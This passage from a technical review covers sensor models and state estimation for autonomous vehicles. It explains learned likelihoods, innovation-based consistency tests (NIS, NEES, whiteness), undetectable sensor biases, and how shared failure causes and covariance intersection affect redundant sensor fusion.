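| REASSEMBLE, assembly tasks (real robot arm) | 0.053 | 95% | 0.032 | 91% |

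The direct estimator was better on both robot datasets, even though, unlike the filters, it didn't use the newest reading. It was also about four times faster. These results are a serious argument against learned likelihoods where the dynamics are hard to model. But training and testing used the same noise formula, and Zhang and Mikelsons caution that their estimator is reliable only in conditions its training data covers. Changing the sensor also means retraining the whole estimator.

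Learned lidar simulators generate whole scans. *Instant LiDAR* (2026) distinguishes generators that learn a distribution of scans from its own method, which reconstructs a particular scene from recorded scans and renders it from new positions. A reviewer can inspect a reconstructed scene but can check a generator only through its outputs. Both kinds need a noise model or density before a filter can use them, because a filter has to compute how probable the actual scan was.

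The usual test compares simulated scans with held-out real ones. *Into the LidarVerse* (2026) uses held-out frames from the recorded route, where real scans are available. This is a sensible test of realism, but it doesn't cover the view from the oncoming lane, which a car may enter in an emergency.

### A classifier as a sensor

The last design uses a trained network's label as the reading instead of modeling the raw reading. As with the obstacle detector, a table of label frequencies serves as the likelihood. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) describes a system that compresses everything between the true state and the network's output into such a table, then updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule.

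This design is among the easiest to review, even though the network may have billions of parameters, because every entry in the table is a frequency with a confidence interval, which a reviewer can recount. Smoothing the table with a formula can undermine this. When Cleaveland and colleagues used their fitted curve directly as the detection model, it worked almost perfectly for an artificial detector that followed a curve of exactly that form. In general, though, the curve's confidence interval didn't contain the true detection rates often enough, because it accounts for uncertainty about the curve's parameters but not for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape.

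The table assumes that the label depends only on the listed state and that errors in successive frames are independent. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) relaxes the first assumption by using a separate table for each environmental condition. The system must then determine the current condition or include it in the state. Using only the label also discards information, since a faint figure and an obvious one may both be labeled "pedestrian". Adding a coarse measure of the network's confidence to the label recovers some of this information but makes the table larger.

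### Networks that only propose

A network can also speed up inference without changing what the sensor model means. In an ordinary particle filter, the transition model may move most particles to states where the new reading is very unlikely. Srivastava and Darve (2026), in *Learning to Bias*, train a network to suggest a better move for each particle, given its previous state x_prev and the new reading. The filter corrects for the suggestion with an importance weight

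w ∝ p(z|x) p(x|x_prev) / q(x|x_prev, z),

where q is the density from which the network drew the new state.

Suppose the explicit model implies a 30% probability of an obstacle, but the network proposes one 90% of the time. Of 1,000 particles, 900 contain an obstacle and have weight 0.3/0.9, or 1/3. The other 100 have weight 0.7/0.1, or 7. The weights total 300 and 700, so the filter's estimate is 30%, matching the explicit model. The network's bias only makes the estimate less precise. The effective sample size, which estimates how many equally weighted particles would give the same precision, falls from 1,000 to 200.

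The Metropolis–Hastings rule can make the same correction. If p is the prior times the likelihood, it accepts a proposed change with probability

min(1, [p(new) q(old|new)] / [p(old) q(new|old)]).

In Gothoskar and colleagues' system, such steps corrected the positions of objects but never their types. If the network that supplied the types mistook a soup can for a coffee can, the correction would only find the best position for a coffee can.

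Exact correction requires that the network can propose every state that has nonzero probability under the explicit model, and that the program can compute every density in the formula. The second condition rules out generators that produce samples without densities. Even when both conditions hold, the correction becomes exact only as the number of particles goes to infinity.

Srivastava and Darve show that a filter with finitely many particles can be far from that limit. In one test, a simulated robot measured its distance and direction to four landmarks, and every filter had the exact sensor model. With 10,000 particles, the ordinary filter had an effective sample size of about 8, and its 90% regions contained the true state only 8% of the time. A filter that used more computation, drawing extra samples to search for good moves, reached an effective sample size of 574 and 74% coverage. The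 learned proposals more than halved the ordinary filter's squared error. In a simpler linear problem with 2,000 particles, they gave an effective sample size of 1,383, compared with 599 for the ordinary filter and 1,386 for the best possible proposal of this kind.

They argue that a poor proposal mainly makes the weights more uneven, which an engineer can monitor. This is true only if some particles reach the states the proposal neglects. Suppose the transition model gives a 1% chance that a pedestrian steps out, but the network has hardly ever seen this and proposes it once in a million draws. A set of 10,000 particles then contains no pedestrian 99% of the time, and the weights may still look even. A simple safeguard is to draw a tenth of the particles from the transition model and use the resulting mixture as q when computing the weights. About ten particles would then contain the pedestrian,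 and the sensor reading could raise their weights.

### What verification can establish

A flow's density integrates to one for every state by construction, even far from the training data. This rules out the bias toward open squares, but a normalized likelihood can still be wrong, as the collapsed Gaussians were. A flow spreads its probability continuously, so it can't give a positive probability to the single outcome "no echo". A lidar model needs a separate term for that outcome, like the maximum-range term in the beam model.

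Bounds can limit how strongly a network's output responds to a change in its input. Zhang and Mikelsons bound the scaling in each layer of their transition flow, which gives proven upper and lower limits on the total stretch. Such limits keep a density from collapsing to a spike, but in a sensor model they also thin the tails. If a flow can stretch one unit of noise to at most 10 cm, a reading that is off by 5 m needs noise at least 50 standard deviations out. The model would assign almost no probability to a pulse that misses the obstacle, even if this happens once in a thousand readings. Sensitivity bounds also apply only to input changes up to the stated size, and fog may change millions of pixels at once.

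Calibration tests compare stated probabilities with observed frequencies, and the result depends on which part of the system is tested. On the real robot arm, one particle filter's 90% intervals contained the truth 92% of the time, although its sensor model was one of the collapsed Gaussians. The test covered the whole filter, and its other parts evidently compensated. Testing the sensor model directly would have exposed the fault with about 50 readings, because the true noise puts 71% of readings within σ of the true value and the Gaussian puts 46% there. Being able to run this direct test is the strongest argument for keeping an explicit p(z|x), even a learned one.

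Conformal prediction produces intervals with a guarantee that holds even if the model is wrong. For 90% intervals, an engineer takes 999 readings with known true states, computes the model's error on each, and uses the 900th smallest error in absolute value as the half-width of future intervals. The next error falls within that half-width with probability at least 90%, provided the 1,000 errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely.

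This assumption limits the method in three ways:

- Consecutive frames of a drive resemble each other more than they resemble frames from next month, so 10,000 frames from ten drives may be worth little more than ten independent samples.
- The 90% is an average. If 5% of the readings come from fog, the intervals could succeed 92% of the time in clear air and 50% in fog. In a region where half the readings come from fog, the same intervals would succeed only 71% of the time.
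- Rare errors need enormous samples. An interval that fails at most once in 10⁷ readings needs about 10⁷ calibration readings, or its width is infinite.

None of these checks automatically remains valid when conditions change. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, assess how well a guarantee holds in a new environment. Like Cleaveland and colleagues, they start from an error table with confidence intervals and a safety proof that covers all error rates within those intervals. They then collect labeled data in the new environment and compute the posterior probability that its true error rates also lie within the intervals.

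For example, suppose the original table puts the detection rate between 93% and 97%. If the network detects 180 of 200 obstacles in the new environment, a uniform prior gives a probability of less than 5% that the rate is still in that range. If it detects 190, which is 95% and the middle of the range, the probability is only about 80%, because 200 readings can't determine the rate more precisely.

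In their tests, the method reliably distinguished the original environment from altered ones. They summarize the result for the whole system with the median over all states, because states with too little data would lower a worst-case figure. Their theorem covers only the most conservative version. A high median means that the table still fits in at least half of the states, but the other half could include the last few meters before an obstacle.

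## Detecting a wrong sensor model during operation

The check that Peper and colleagues propose needs labeled data, which a vehicle on the road doesn't have. However, the vehicle's filter predicts every reading. If the sensor model, the motion model and the inference are all correct, the innovations (the differences between actual and predicted readings) follow a known distribution. The vehicle can look for departures from that distribution without extra equipment.

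### The size of one innovation

The filter computes how large its innovations should be. For the innovation ν = z − Hx⁻, the predicted covariance is S = HP⁻Hᵀ + R, the uncertainty of the prediction plus the noise of the sensor. The normalized innovation squared (NIS) compares the two:

NIS = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

For a single-number reading, the normalized innovation squared (NIS) is the squared innovation divided by its variance. In the lidar example, an innovation of 0.12 m gives an NIS of 0.12²/0.0109, or about 1.3. If the filter's assumptions hold, the NIS follows a chi-square distribution whose mean is the number of components in the reading. The table gives the limits that a correct filter stays below with a stated probability.

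| Probability | One component | Two components |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.84 | 5.99 |
| 99% | 6.63 | 9.21 |
| 99.9% | 10.83 | 13.82 |

A value of 1.3 is ordinary. The stray reading of 25.00 m would have had a NIS of about 2,300.

*Online tests of Kalman filter consistency* (Piché, 2016) shows that this test is equivalent to asking how improbable the reading was under the model's prediction. The same question makes sense for a beam model, although the chi-square limits no longer apply.

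### False alarms and delays

At 10 readings a second, a perfect filter with a 99.9% limit raises 36 false alarms an hour. Reducing this to one in a thousand hours would require a limit of 34.8 for a two-component reading, which corresponds to an innovation 5.9 standard deviations out. Few engineers have enough data to know their sensor's error rate that far into the tails. They can instead keep the 99.9% limit and require three exceedances in a row. Detection then takes 0.3 seconds, and if the errors are independent, false alarms occur about once in 28,000 hours. The errors may not be independent, however, because one patch of glare can cause all three exceedances.

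Detecting smaller faults requires longer windows. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) uses the fact that K times the average NIS over K readings has a chi-square distribution with Km degrees of freedom, where m is the number of components. For 50 two-component readings, the average should lie between 1.48 and 2.59 in 95% of windows. If a dirty lens increases the variance of the innovations by half, single readings exceed 5.99 about 14% of the time instead of 5%, which is hard to notice. The 50-reading average rises to about 3.0 and falls outside the range in about 83% of windows. But the window takes five seconds to fill, and a car at 20 m/s covers 100 m in that time. A monitor can run both short and long windows, since a large fault will trigger the short one at once.

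Squaring the innovations discards their sign, which makes the NIS a weak test for a constant offset. For one-component readings, an offset of half a standard deviation raises the expected NIS from 1 to 1.25. An average over 50 readings would usually still fall within its band of 0.65 to 1.43. The average of the same 50 innovations without squaring would be about 3.5 of its own standard deviations from zero.

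*Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) explains that an average NIS above the expected value points to overconfidence or a significant bias, and one below it to a pessimistic filter. Pessimism hides faults. Suppose the lidar filter has settled, with the vehicle driving 1 m between readings, and one reading arrives 0.40 m from the prediction. With the correct noise setting of 0.03 m, its NIS is 39. With an inflated setting of 0.30 m, its NIS is 1.5 and the fault goes unnoticed. The inflation is easy to detect, because the average NIS in normal driving would be only about 0.09.

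### Patterns across innovations

A correct filter has already used everything in past readings that helps predict the next one, so its innovations should be uncorrelated over time, or "white". The test in *Adaptive Control* (2024) subtracts the mean from N residuals ε and computes their normalized autocorrelation at each lag i:

RN(i) = Σ ε(t)ε(t−i) / Σ ε(t)²

If the residuals are white and their number N is large, their normalized sample autocorrelation at any nonzero lag is approximately Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√N. For a 3% false-alarm rate at each lag, the limits are ±2.17/√N, or ±0.09 for a minute of readings at 10 a second (N = 600). Testing many lags raises the overall false-alarm rate.

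Weather centers use the same mathematics to combine forecasts with observations. In *Bias and data assimilation*, Dee plots the spectrum of the differences between forecast temperatures and those measured by weather balloons. The spectrum would be flat if the differences were uncorrelated in time, but it has a strong daily peak. Dee suggests that near the ground, the forecast model may underestimate the temperature difference between day and night. Higher up, the sun probably heats the instruments. A daily peak can therefore come from a model error at one height and a sensor error at another.

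Errors can also be correlated between the components of one reading. Haydon and Brashar, in *A Monitor for Correlated Kalman Filter Innovations*, simulated pairs of normalized innovations with a correlation of 0.5. Each had the correct variance, so the average NIS stayed at 2, and the usual tests detected the problem less than 2% of the time. Their test uses the sample covariance C of L innovations with M components:

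L × (tr C − ln det C − M)

The test statistic is zero when the components are uncorrelated with variance 1. For 100 pairs with a sample correlation of 0.5, it is 28.8, while the limit for a 1% false-alarm rate is 11.3. The test detected the correlation 99% of the time. In the second simulation, a receiver measured its distance to two satellites, with errors correlated at 0.9 that the filter treated as independent. The new test flagged every run within 26 seconds, whereas the average-type test flagged only about 6% of runs at any given time.

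### Comparing the estimate with the truth

All of these tests concern predicted readings. The normalized estimation error squared (NEES) tests the estimate itself:

NEES = eᵀ P⁻¹ e,

where e is the difference between the estimated and the true state and P is the covariance that the filter reports. Its expected value is the number of state components. As *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes, it requires the true state, so engineers can compute it only in simulation or with an external reference.

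The two statistics can give very different results. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026) compares four vehicle trackers on a recorded driving dataset and reports how often each statistic for position fell inside its 90% interval. Ideally, both figures would be 90%.

| Tracker | NIS inside | NEES inside |
|---|---|---|
| OAFuser | 79% | 33% |
| Unscented Kalman filter | 75% | 45% |
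| AM-KNet-CM | 66% | 59% |
| Basic KalmanNet | 60% | 77% |

The trackers rank in exactly the opposite order by NIS and by NEES, so an engineer who chose a tracker by its innovations would have chosen the one with the least trustworthy uncertainty estimates. One possible explanation is that the trackers with the best NIS followed the detections closely, including the errors in them.

A high NEES can come from the inference algorithm even when the sensor model is right. *Probe Sets for Nonlinear Kalman Filtering* (2026) tested filters that estimate a battery's charge and health, using a NEES scaled to have an ideal value of 1. Published filters were sometimes overconfident by several orders of magnitude when measurement noise was low, while a new method scored between 0.98 and 1.85. An average NEES for the whole state can also hide differences between its components. In *Extended Kalman Filter-Based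 State Estimation for a Nine-Compartment Nonlinear Epidemic Model* (2026), the total was 1.93, below the consistency band of 2.59 to 3.44. The estimates for hospital cases and deaths were consistent, but the filter overstated the uncertainty of its vaccination estimate, which lowered the total.

### Sensor, motion model or real surprise

A failed test shows that some part of the system is wrong, but not which part. Dee writes the average innovation as the sensor's bias minus the prediction's bias, and notes that there is "no general method" for telling the two biases apart using that average alone.

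If one sensor's innovations change while those of the other sensors stay normal, that sensor is the likely cause. An engineer can also skip readings and predict farther ahead to help distinguish motion-model errors from sensor errors, because motion-model errors accumulate over the longer interval while the sensor's noise stays the same. If only one object is affected and the new readings agree with each other, something on the road has probably changed.

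Weather forecasters have used such clues successfully. Dee describes a case in which the difference between satellite readings of the upper atmosphere and forecasts varied by about 3 °C with the seasons, in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. This pattern strongly suggested that the forecast model was the main source of error, and independent data confirmed it.

Formal methods for separating sensor errors from motion-model errors depend on assumptions about one of the two. *An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics* (2026) proves, for linear systems, that correlated innovations imply correlated motion noise, provided the sensor's noise is white and independent of the motion. A lidar whose error persists from one reading to the next violates that condition, so the method could attribute a sensor fault to the motion model. *The Noise Covariances of Linear Gaussian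 Systems with Unknown Inputs* (2022) analyzes a standard technique that estimates the sensor and motion noise levels from the correlations between innovations. If an unmodeled force also acts on the system, the technique can't determine the two levels uniquely.

*Resilient Decentralized Radar-LiDAR-Inertial Odometry in Challenging Subterranean Environments* (Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that carries a lidar and several radars through tunnels, where smoke can blind the lidar. To find a faulty sensor, the robot runs one filter that uses all the sensors and others that each leave one out. It compares the filters' position estimates and drops a sensor when the difference is too large. It adjusts the limits on this difference as it runs, because no fixed limit suits both clear and smoky tunnels. The localization error was 2.17, which is 27% lower than the 2.99 for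 a single filter with all sensors. That result comes from the run without smoke, so it doesn't measure how well the system handles the fault it was built for. Every filter also uses the same motion sensor, so the comparison might not reveal a fault in that sensor, which would affect all the estimates.

### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response is to reject the reading. This works for isolated stray pulses, but it can also discard the first readings of a pedestrian, as a heavy-tailed likelihood can.

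Rejecting readings also distorts later tests. According to *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, a 95% limit on two-component readings lowers the average NIS of the accepted readings from 2 to 1.685, even when every model is correct. If the tracker also picks the nearest of two candidate readings, the average falls to 0.911. A filter that tunes its noise setting R to bring the average back to 2 therefore underestimates the sensor's noise. In the paper's simulation, R fell to 0.797 of its true value, and the filter accepted 91.0% of readings instead of 93.6%. Dividing the accepted NIS values by a correction factor of 0.842 kept R at 1.042 of its true value. The correction also lowered the position error from 4.9 to 4.1, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

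A common form of adaptation is to raise R after large innovations, which suits a lidar that becomes noisier in rain. But if the cause is a bias, raising R returns the NIS to normal and leaves the estimate wrong. *Robust Filtering* (2025) instead estimates whether each component of the reading has a bias and how large it is. In simulations, this method tolerated both temporary and lasting biases better than similar filters.

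A system can also keep several sensor models and use Bayes' rule to choose among them. If the innovations should have a standard deviation of 0.064 m in clear air and 0.25 m in heavy rain, one innovation of 0.20 m favors rain over clear air by a factor of about 25. The system can only choose among conditions that someone anticipated.

If no model fits, the vehicle should slow down or stop. Stopping in a traffic lane is itself dangerous, so an alarm that sounds 36 times an hour can't be used to trigger a stop. Dee points out that correcting a bias is also risky, because blaming the wrong source forces the estimate to agree with the biased one. If the source of a bias is uncertain, leaving it uncorrected may be the safest option.

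### The errors that leave no trace

Suppose the sensor has a constant bias b that the sensor model omits, so the readings are

z = Hx + b + noise.

If some change of state c satisfies Hc = b, then

z = H(x + c) + noise.

Suppose a sensor's constant bias makes its readings in state x match those of an unbiased sensor in state x + c. For the match to last, the shifted state must also obey the motion model, which for a constant shift means Fc = c. Once the initial estimate has lost its influence, the innovations depend only on the readings and the models, so they are the same in both cases and no test on them can detect the bias.

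A range sensor that always reads 10 cm too long meets both conditions. The shift adds 10 cm to the distance and nothing to the speed, and an obstacle 10 cm farther away approaches at the same rate. In the lidar example, the bias adds about 0.9 to the expected NIS of the first reading, which is too little to notice. The gain of 0.92 moves the estimate most of the way to the wrong distance. After a few more readings, the filter reports a standard deviation of 2.7 cm, but the obstacle is 10 cm closer than estimated. The filter's average NIS is 1, as it should be, while its average NEES is about 15. Adding the bias to the state can't reveal it either, just as more readings of the same wall couldn't reveal their shared error.

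In *Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction*, Bach (2026) proves the corresponding result for errors in a linear forecast model. If shifting the state by c doesn't change the readings, a model with the bias (I − F)c produces the same observations as a model without it, except for the effect of the starting state. No method that uses only the observations can tell the two models apart, however long the record.

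Biases that change with the state are easier to find. A lidar that overstates distances by 1% would disagree with the odometry by 10 cm after the vehicle drives 10 m toward an obstacle. But a tire 1% larger than the odometry assumes causes the same disagreement, because the vehicle travels farther than the odometry reports. The disagreement would again show only that either the lidar or the odometry is wrong.

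*5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (Gurung, Sathananthan and Pokhrel, 2026) simulates a cellular base station that tracks a drone from the echoes of a phone's signal. The average NIS was 0.55 when it should have been 3, which suggested that the filter was too cautious. But the average NEES was 23.29 when it should have been 4, which showed that the filter was badly overconfident. The range measurements were consistently off by about 8 m in the same direction, with a spread of only 2.3 m, and each new one reduced the filter's estimated uncertainty around the wrong position. The filter also assumed a fixed height and a constant velocity, which contributed to the error. Changing R can't bring both statistics to their expected values, because a larger R lowers both and a smaller R raises both.

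### What makes a bias visible

Detecting such a bias requires information that the bias doesn't affect. The most direct source is a known reference target. If a car passes a pole whose distance is known from a survey, the reading minus that distance is the bias plus noise. With 3 cm of noise, averaging 100 readings determines the bias to 0.3 cm, apart from any error caused by the pole's surface.

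A second sensor beside the first works in a similar way. UCAR (2021), a consortium for atmospheric research, recommends using the difference between a trusted and a biased instrument at the same place:

(Hx + b + v₁) − (Hx + v₂) = b + v₁ − v₂

When two sensors' measurements of the same quantity are compared, the state cancels, so errors in the motion model can't affect the result. Satellite navigation receivers make a related comparison among satellites, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. A second lidar of the same model would reveal a fault in one unit, such as the offsets that differed between Lee and colleagues' six lidars, but detecting a flaw in the design takes a different kind of sensor.

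Weather forecasting relies on "anchor observations", which have almost no bias. The most important come from weather balloons, though these also need bias corrections, and from satellite signals that bend as they pass through the atmosphere. *The importance of the timing of anchor observations* (Fowler, Francis and colleagues, 2025) shows why they are needed. Forecasting systems estimate each satellite instrument's bias by comparing its readings with the forecast and with other observations. If the forecast is biased too, the correction absorbs part of that bias, and the corrected readings then support the forecast's error. Anchor observations late in the period being analyzed are the most useful for preventing this, because the forecast has had time to drift away from them.

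A new sensor can introduce a bias that close agreement between repeated runs does not reveal. Gurung and colleagues made the drone's height measurable in two ways, each of which reduced the variation in final height across five runs from 12.7 m to 0.2 m. With a second transmitter, the estimate was 55.3 m for a true height of 55 m. With a two-row antenna, the estimate had a bias of 6 m.

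## Combining sensors that may share errors

A second sensor can reveal a bias in the first only if it doesn't share that bias. Shared errors also limit the safety gained from adding sensors. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, and their failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². They suggest this could apply to a vehicle that detects objects separately with lidar, cameras and radar.

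### What a small shared cause does

Suppose a camera and a radar each miss an obstacle with probability 10⁻³. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle with probability 10⁻⁶. Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's misses have a cause that disables both. The probability that both miss is then

0.05 × 10⁻³ + (0.95 × 10⁻³)² = 5.1 × 10⁻⁵,

about 50 times higher. Better sensors also help less than the rule predicts. If both become ten times more reliable and the shared fraction stays at 5%, joint misses fall by a factor of ten instead of a hundred. Adding a third sensor that the same cause disables hardly lowers the figure at all.

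*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) uses redundancy to reach a target of 10⁻⁹ dangerous sensing mistakes per hour. Three subsystems vote on whether a situation is dangerous, and the majority decides. The paper assumes that the probability of two subsystems making the same kind of mistake together, either a missed danger or a false alarm, is at most c times the product of their separate probabilities. If each subsystem makes each kind of mistake with probability at most p, the vote is wrong with probability at most 6cp², where the 6 comes from three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of mistake. With c near 1, p can be about 10⁻⁵, so each subsystem needs on the order of 10⁵ test examples instead of 10⁹.

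But a shared cause raises c well above 1. With a shared fraction of 5%, c is about 0.05/p, which is 50 at p = 10⁻³ and 5,000 at p = 10⁻⁵. If the cause affects all three subsystems, meeting the target requires p = 10⁻⁸, and most of the saving disappears.

The paper defends its assumption by comparing how sensors fail. Radar works in bad weather but can be misled by irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but the paper expects them to make different mistakes, with the camera missing objects and the lidar reporting ghosts. This is only partly convincing, because fog also makes lidar miss things. In tunnel tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, fog severely degraded the lidar and left the radar unaffected. If the camera and the lidar both miss a pedestrian in fog, they outvote the radar that detected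 her. The paper argues more convincingly that lidar ghosts would make the car drive slowly in fog, so a mistake would do less harm.

### Other things that sensors share

Mud or ice on a lidar's window blocks its beam, and deposits on a radar's cover weaken its signal, so the same slush can affect every sensor on the front of a car. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* argues that redundancy can also fail when the fault is in the software, the calibration or a combination of causes. Calibration faults are hard to notice because each sensor still appears to work normally. If a roof rack that carries all the sensors turns by 1°, every sensor places an object 50 m away about 0.9 m to one side, so their measurements still agree.

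A shared clock has a similar effect. The fault-injection software released with that paper delays sensor data by up to 0.8 seconds at 10 frames a second. If a common clock made all the data 0.1 seconds late while a car approached an obstacle at 20 m/s, every sensor would place the obstacle 2 m too far away. A map can also be a shared source of error. The 2017 system uses a map to convert an object's place in the camera image into a position on the road, so an error in the map shifts the camera's estimates. The same error would shift the lidar and radar estimates if they used that map. An attacker can also target several sensors at once.

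Sometimes fusion itself creates dependence between estimates. Suppose car A sends car B an estimate of an obstacle's position with a variance of 1 m². B hasn't detected the obstacle, so it stores the estimate and later sends it back. If A treats the message as independent evidence, its variance falls to 0.5 m². After ten such exchanges, A's standard deviation is about 3 cm, although neither car has taken a new reading.

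The same thing can happen inside one robot. Mukherjee and colleagues combine filters that each leave out one sensor, and their formula assumes that the filters' errors are uncorrelated. With five sensors, any two of these filters share three. If the sensors had independent errors with a variance of 1 each, every filter would have a variance of 1/4. Combining the five filters as if they were independent would give a variance of 1/20, but the lowest variance possible with these five sensors is 1/5. The reported standard deviation would be half the true one.

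### How strongly failures correlate

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how often neural networks fail on the same inputs. If two networks each fail with a small probability p, and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with probability of about

ρp + p².

ρ plays the same role as the shared fraction of 5%. Pairs of networks were trained to recognize handwritten letters or small photographs. With the same training data, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. With separate training data, it was still about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. Changing a network's architecture or its starting values made almost no difference.

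On the images where the networks were least uncertain, their failures coincided almost perfectly, even when the networks had separate training data. A second confident network therefore adds little protection against the first one's confident errors. Penalizing the networks for making the same mistakes brought the correlation below 0.3 but lowered their average accuracy from 91% to 72%.

In the experiment closest to using different sensors, five networks received views of the same three-dimensional digits from different angles, and their failures had an average correlation of about 0.25. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their results don't apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ from one another much more than two views of a digit do. Their networks also failed on 9% to 34% of the letters and photographs, and rare failures may behave differently. Public measurements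 of how often a real camera, lidar and radar fail together are hard to find. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) analyzes two redundant sensors with environmental causes of failure, but its data don't come from a real system.

Even a low correlation between two sensors' misses can make them too likely to miss the same obstacle. If each sensor misses one obstacle reading in a million and their misses are independent, both miss with probability 10⁻¹², which meets the earlier target of about 3 × 10⁻¹². With a correlation of 0.01, that probability rises to about 10⁻⁸, more than 3,000 times the target.

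Butler and Finelli's objection, that independence is as hard to verify as the target, applies here too. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that two subsystems with a tolerated joint failure probability p_tol need about z²/p_tol paired tests, where z² is between about 3 and 14 depending on the confidence required. Testing the system directly takes between 3/p_tol and 9/p_tol tests. The ranges are similar because the tester is looking for the same rare joint failures in both cases.

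### Covariance intersection

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced covariance intersection in 1997 to combine two estimates of a continuous quantity, such as position, without needing to know how their errors are correlated. Let the estimates be x_A and x_B, with covariances P_A and P_B.

1. Choose a weight ω between 0 and 1. Gammelli and colleagues suggest the value that minimizes the trace of the combined covariance (the sum of its variances) or the logarithm of its determinant.
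2. Compute the combined covariance P from P⁻¹ = ω P_A⁻¹ + (1 − ω) P_B⁻¹.
3. Compute the combined estimate x = P [ω P_A⁻¹ x_A + (1 − ω) P_B⁻¹ x_B].

Fusion that assumes independence uses the same formulas with both weights equal to 1.

The guarantee holds for every ω. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) states that if neither input covariance understates the real error, the combined covariance doesn't either. The proof starts from the error in x, which is P times a weighted average of P_A⁻¹e_A and P_B⁻¹e_B, where e_A and e_B are the errors in the two inputs. The covariance of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the covariances, whatever the correlation. That average is at most P⁻¹, so the covariance of the error is at most P P⁻¹ P, which is P.

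For example, suppose a radar's error variance is 1 m² in distance and 4 m² sideways, and a camera's is 4 m² in distance and 1 m² sideways. Assuming independent errors gives a combined variance of 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8 m² on each axis, while covariance intersection with ω = 1/2 gives 1/(1/2 + 1/8) = 1.6 m². Both methods produce the same position estimate. If the errors are independent, 0.8 m² is correct and 1.6 m² is twice the true variance. But under the worst possible correlation, the true variance along the diagonal between the two axes is 1.6 m².

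The radar alone has a variance of 1 for distance, lower than the 1.6 from covariance intersection. Covariance intersection keeps the whole position estimate from being overconfident, so a car that needs only the distance to the obstacle should use the radar's estimate.

When both estimates are of a single number, covariance intersection can't reduce the variance below that of the better estimate. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates, each with a reported variance of 1. Fusing them as independent would give a variance of 0.5, while covariance intersection gives 1 for every ω. If one estimate has a smaller variance, the best ω puts all the weight on it. *State Estimation* (2026) calls the method pessimistic because it can't use any independent information in the estimates.

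Covariance intersection also assumes that each input's reported uncertainty is correct. If two lidars each report an uncertainty of 0.3 cm instead of 1.04 cm because they ignore a shared error, as the earlier lidar did, the combined uncertainty is still 0.3 cm.

### Using partial knowledge of the correlation

Engineers usually know something about where errors come from. Split covariance intersection uses this knowledge to separate each variance into a part due to errors the sensors may share and a part due to errors known to be independent. It divides the possibly shared part by ω for one sensor and by 1 − ω for the other, adds the independent part back, and then combines the estimates as if they were independent.

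Suppose two lidars measure the same wall. Each has 3 cm of independent noise per reading and a constant error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The constant error might be the same in both. The table gives the standard deviation of the combined estimate in centimeters, with ω = 1/2.

| Method | One reading each | 100 readings each |
|---|---|---|
| Independent fusion | 2.24 | 0.74 |
| Covariance intersection | 3.16 | 1.04 |
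| Split covariance intersection | 2.35 | 1.02 |
| True value if both lidars have the same constant error | 2.35 | 1.02 |
| True value if their constant errors are unrelated | 2.24 | 0.74 |

When each lidar takes one reading, the split method loses almost no precision, because most of the error is independent noise. With 100 readings each, the constant error dominates, and the split method gives nearly as large an uncertainty as the ordinary one. The method depends on good evidence for how the error is split. If the lidars also shared some of the 3 cm of noise, the reported uncertainty would be too small.

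Other methods use knowledge of how the dependence arose. Ajgl and Straka (2024), in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, distinguish "common information" from "common noise". Two estimates have common information if, for instance, both already include the same map, and common noise if the same disturbance entered both. For common information, inverse covariance intersection, published by Noack and colleagues in 2017, uses

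P⁻¹ = P_A⁻¹ + P_B⁻¹ − [ω P_A + (1 − ω) P_B]⁻¹.

In the radar and camera example, this gives a variance of 1.18 on each axis, compared with 0.8 for independent fusion and 1.6 for covariance intersection. Ajgl and Straka, who work on the corresponding problem for common noise, describe fusion with no knowledge of the correlation as mature and fusion with partial knowledge as an active research area.

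### When the correlation can't be measured

Covariance intersection has a simple counterpart for yes/no failures. Two sensors can't both fail more often than the more reliable one does, however correlated their failures are. A designer who knows nothing about the dependence can therefore safely claim only the reliability of the best sensor.

To claim more, the designer has to identify the shared causes. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) treats the driving scenario itself as a common cause and estimates each sensor's performance separately in each one. Suppose two sensors each miss one in 10,000 obstacles in clear air and one in 50 in fog, and 1% of obstacles appear in fog. Each sensor then misses about 3 in 10,000 overall, and multiplying these averages gives a joint miss rate of 9 × 10⁻⁸. If the sensors err independently within each condition, the correct rate is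 4 × 10⁻⁶, about 45 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from fog.

A tester would need about 2.5 million obstacles in ordinary traffic to see ten joint misses, but only 25,000 on a test track with artificial fog. More than ten joint misses among those 25,000 would suggest that the sensors share a further cause of error within the fog. The framework recommends test tracks for rare, dangerous scenarios like this. It also warns that data from an existing fleet can't be used to predict the safety of a new system with newer sensors. As with a single sensor, nobody can prove that the list of conditions is complete.

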